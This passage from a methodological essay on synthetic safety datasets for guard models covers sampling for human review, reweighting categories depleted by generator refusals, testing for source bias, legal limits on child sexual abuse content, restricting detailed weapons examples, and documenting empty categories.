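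A sample that is large enough for a whole dataset may be too small for its categories. *NodeSyn* (2026) calculates that people should review at least 354 of 4,459 generated items for a margin of error of five percentage points. Spread over 20 categories, 354 items would be about 18 per category, with a margin of roughly 23 points. A developer who wants an estimate for self-harm requests therefore has to draw a separate sample of them.

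Readers need to see both the outputs the filter removed and those it kept, because it can make mistakes in either group. If a model does most of the sorting, *Measuring What Matters* (2025) recommends the Alternative Annotator Test, a statistical method for judging whether a model's labels can reliably replace human annotators' labels.

Reading the dataset can't reveal requests that the generator never wrote, so the audit also needs an independent source of examples. Expert-written requests or chat logs would work, as long as nobody has filtered them by whether models refuse them. Incident records are another option. *SSP-Bench* (2026) drew 830 of its 1,768 safety items from AIAAC, a public collection of incidents involving AI. A developer could sort such incidents into the dataset's subcategories and look for kinds of harm that the generator left out. For a closer comparison, software can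 find the most similar generated request for each independent one, and people can read the independent requests that have no close match. The independent source will have its own gaps, so this check can't prove that the dataset is complete.

The published table has to start with the number of attempts. *SSP-Bench* reports 4,656 candidates and 1,768 final items for its safety data. But the candidates were counted after duplicate removal and validation, so readers can't tell from either figure how many attempts the generator refused.

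### Reweighting what remains

If the generator complies at least sometimes, weights can restore the planned mix. Refusals multiply the share of each kind of request $x$ by $1-r(x)$, up to a constant, so the developer can cancel the effect by giving each kept request the weight

$$w(x)=\frac{1}{1-r(x)}$$

If the generator refuses a kind of request 80 per cent of the time, each request of that kind then counts five times in training. If it refuses 99 per cent of the time, each counts 100 times. If the developer has also removed softened requests and other failures, the yield for that kind of request replaces $1-r(x)$.

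Large weights make the result depend on very few examples. In the invented sexual-content category with 1,000 requests, about 952 are of a kind refused 80 per cent of the time and 48 are of a kind refused 99 per cent of the time. Weighting makes the two kinds count almost equally, but it reduces the effective sample size (the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) to about 181.

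The weights are uncertain. A yield of 7 usable requests out of 200, or 3.5 per cent, implies a weight of about 29, but the confidence interval for that weight runs from 14 to 59. The log also records yields only for the subcategories in the instructions, so the developer has to assume that the generator refuses all kinds of request within a subcategory at the same rate.

Where the generator always refuses, $r(x)$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The dataset has no requests there to weight. Giving more weight to similar requests would only repeat them, and repetition was a poor substitute for variety in Karne's experiments. Only a new source, such as another generator or human writers, can fill that part of the dataset.

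### Testing for source bias

Adding a new source creates the risk that a guard model will learn to recognise the generator instead of the harm. To test for this, a developer can train a small classifier to tell which generator wrote a request, using only requests with the same label and subcategory. The label must be the same because otherwise, if one generator wrote most of the unsafe requests, the classifier could guess the generator from the harm alone.

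The test set should contain equal numbers of requests from each generator, and all variants of one seed should go into either the training set or the test set. With two generators and 200 test requests, guessing would be right about half the time and would seldom exceed 57 per cent accuracy. Accuracy of 90 per cent would mean that the generators leave recognisable traces. The developer could then match the requests for length, remove fixed openings and closing remarks, and repeat the test to find out which features identified the generator.

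The developer also needs to count each writer's safe and unsafe requests, because recognisable traces of a writer do most harm when the proportions differ between writers. Test classifier accuracy near 50 per cent is reassuring but not conclusive, because a guard model is usually larger and may detect subtler differences.

### Categories that should stay empty or restricted

Some gaps should not be filled with generated text. Sexual text about children is the clearest case, and the law differs by country.

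The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection. The government's factsheet on the Act (2026) describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material and an extension of the law on "paedophile manuals" to AI-generated material. In August 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed section 72, on image-generators in England and Wales, as prospective, meaning not yet in force.

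These measures mainly target images, models and guidance for abusers, and do not clearly settle whether a single written request is lawful. But guidance can be plain text, so a generator that also answered such a request might produce something unlawful.

While the Act was still a bill, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) proposed a "technology testing defence" for testing AI models for illegal sexual material. Writing training data is different from testing a model, so a developer can't assume that this kind of defence would cover it.

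In the United States, section 1466A of the federal criminal code covers computer-generated images only if they are also legally obscene, according to Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*. This is a law firm's unofficial reading, and text may still be illegal under other obscenity laws. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2025) finds that state laws mostly target what models produce, not the models themselves. This gives dataset developers little protection, because whoever prompts the generator creates the output.

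Two proposals suggest that legal protection for US testers is missing or uncertain. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers want Congress to let companies test their models for such material without fear of prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states to protect good-faith prevention work. Until the law is clear, a developer should leave this category out of the generator's instructions and take legal advice before obtaining examples elsewhere.

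It is better to restrict detailed weapons requests than to omit them entirely, because the hazard comes from particular details. Refusals won't reliably keep those details out. Of the 32 models that Quan and colleagues asked for toxin designs, 20 refused fewer than 5 per cent of the requests, and only five refused more than 90 per cent. The developer therefore has to set the limit, for instance by allowing requests that state a dangerous aim but excluding any that contain part of a procedure. Specialists can write and review the few detailed examples that a guard model needs, and the developer can keep those out of the public release.

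### Declaring an omission

An empty category can mean that the developer never tried to fill it, that every attempt failed, or that the requests exist but are not public. A bare zero in a table fits all three. The dataset's documentation needs to say which one applies and what follows for anyone who uses the data. For a category left empty on legal grounds, it could say:

> This dataset contains no examples of sexual content involving children because generating them was not attempted, for legal reasons. A guard model trained on it may miss such requests, and a high score on its test set is no evidence that the model catches them. This category needs a separate safeguard.

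For weapons, the entry could give the number of attempts and usable requests, describe the details the developer excluded, and explain who may apply to see the restricted examples. It should also warn that a guard trained only on the public part may miss requests in technical language.

The declaration also affects how people report results. If developers plan a dataset with 12 categories and one ends up empty, an average score covers only 11, and anyone who quotes the score should name the missing category with it. A company that deploys the guard model can then see that it needs another safeguard for that category.
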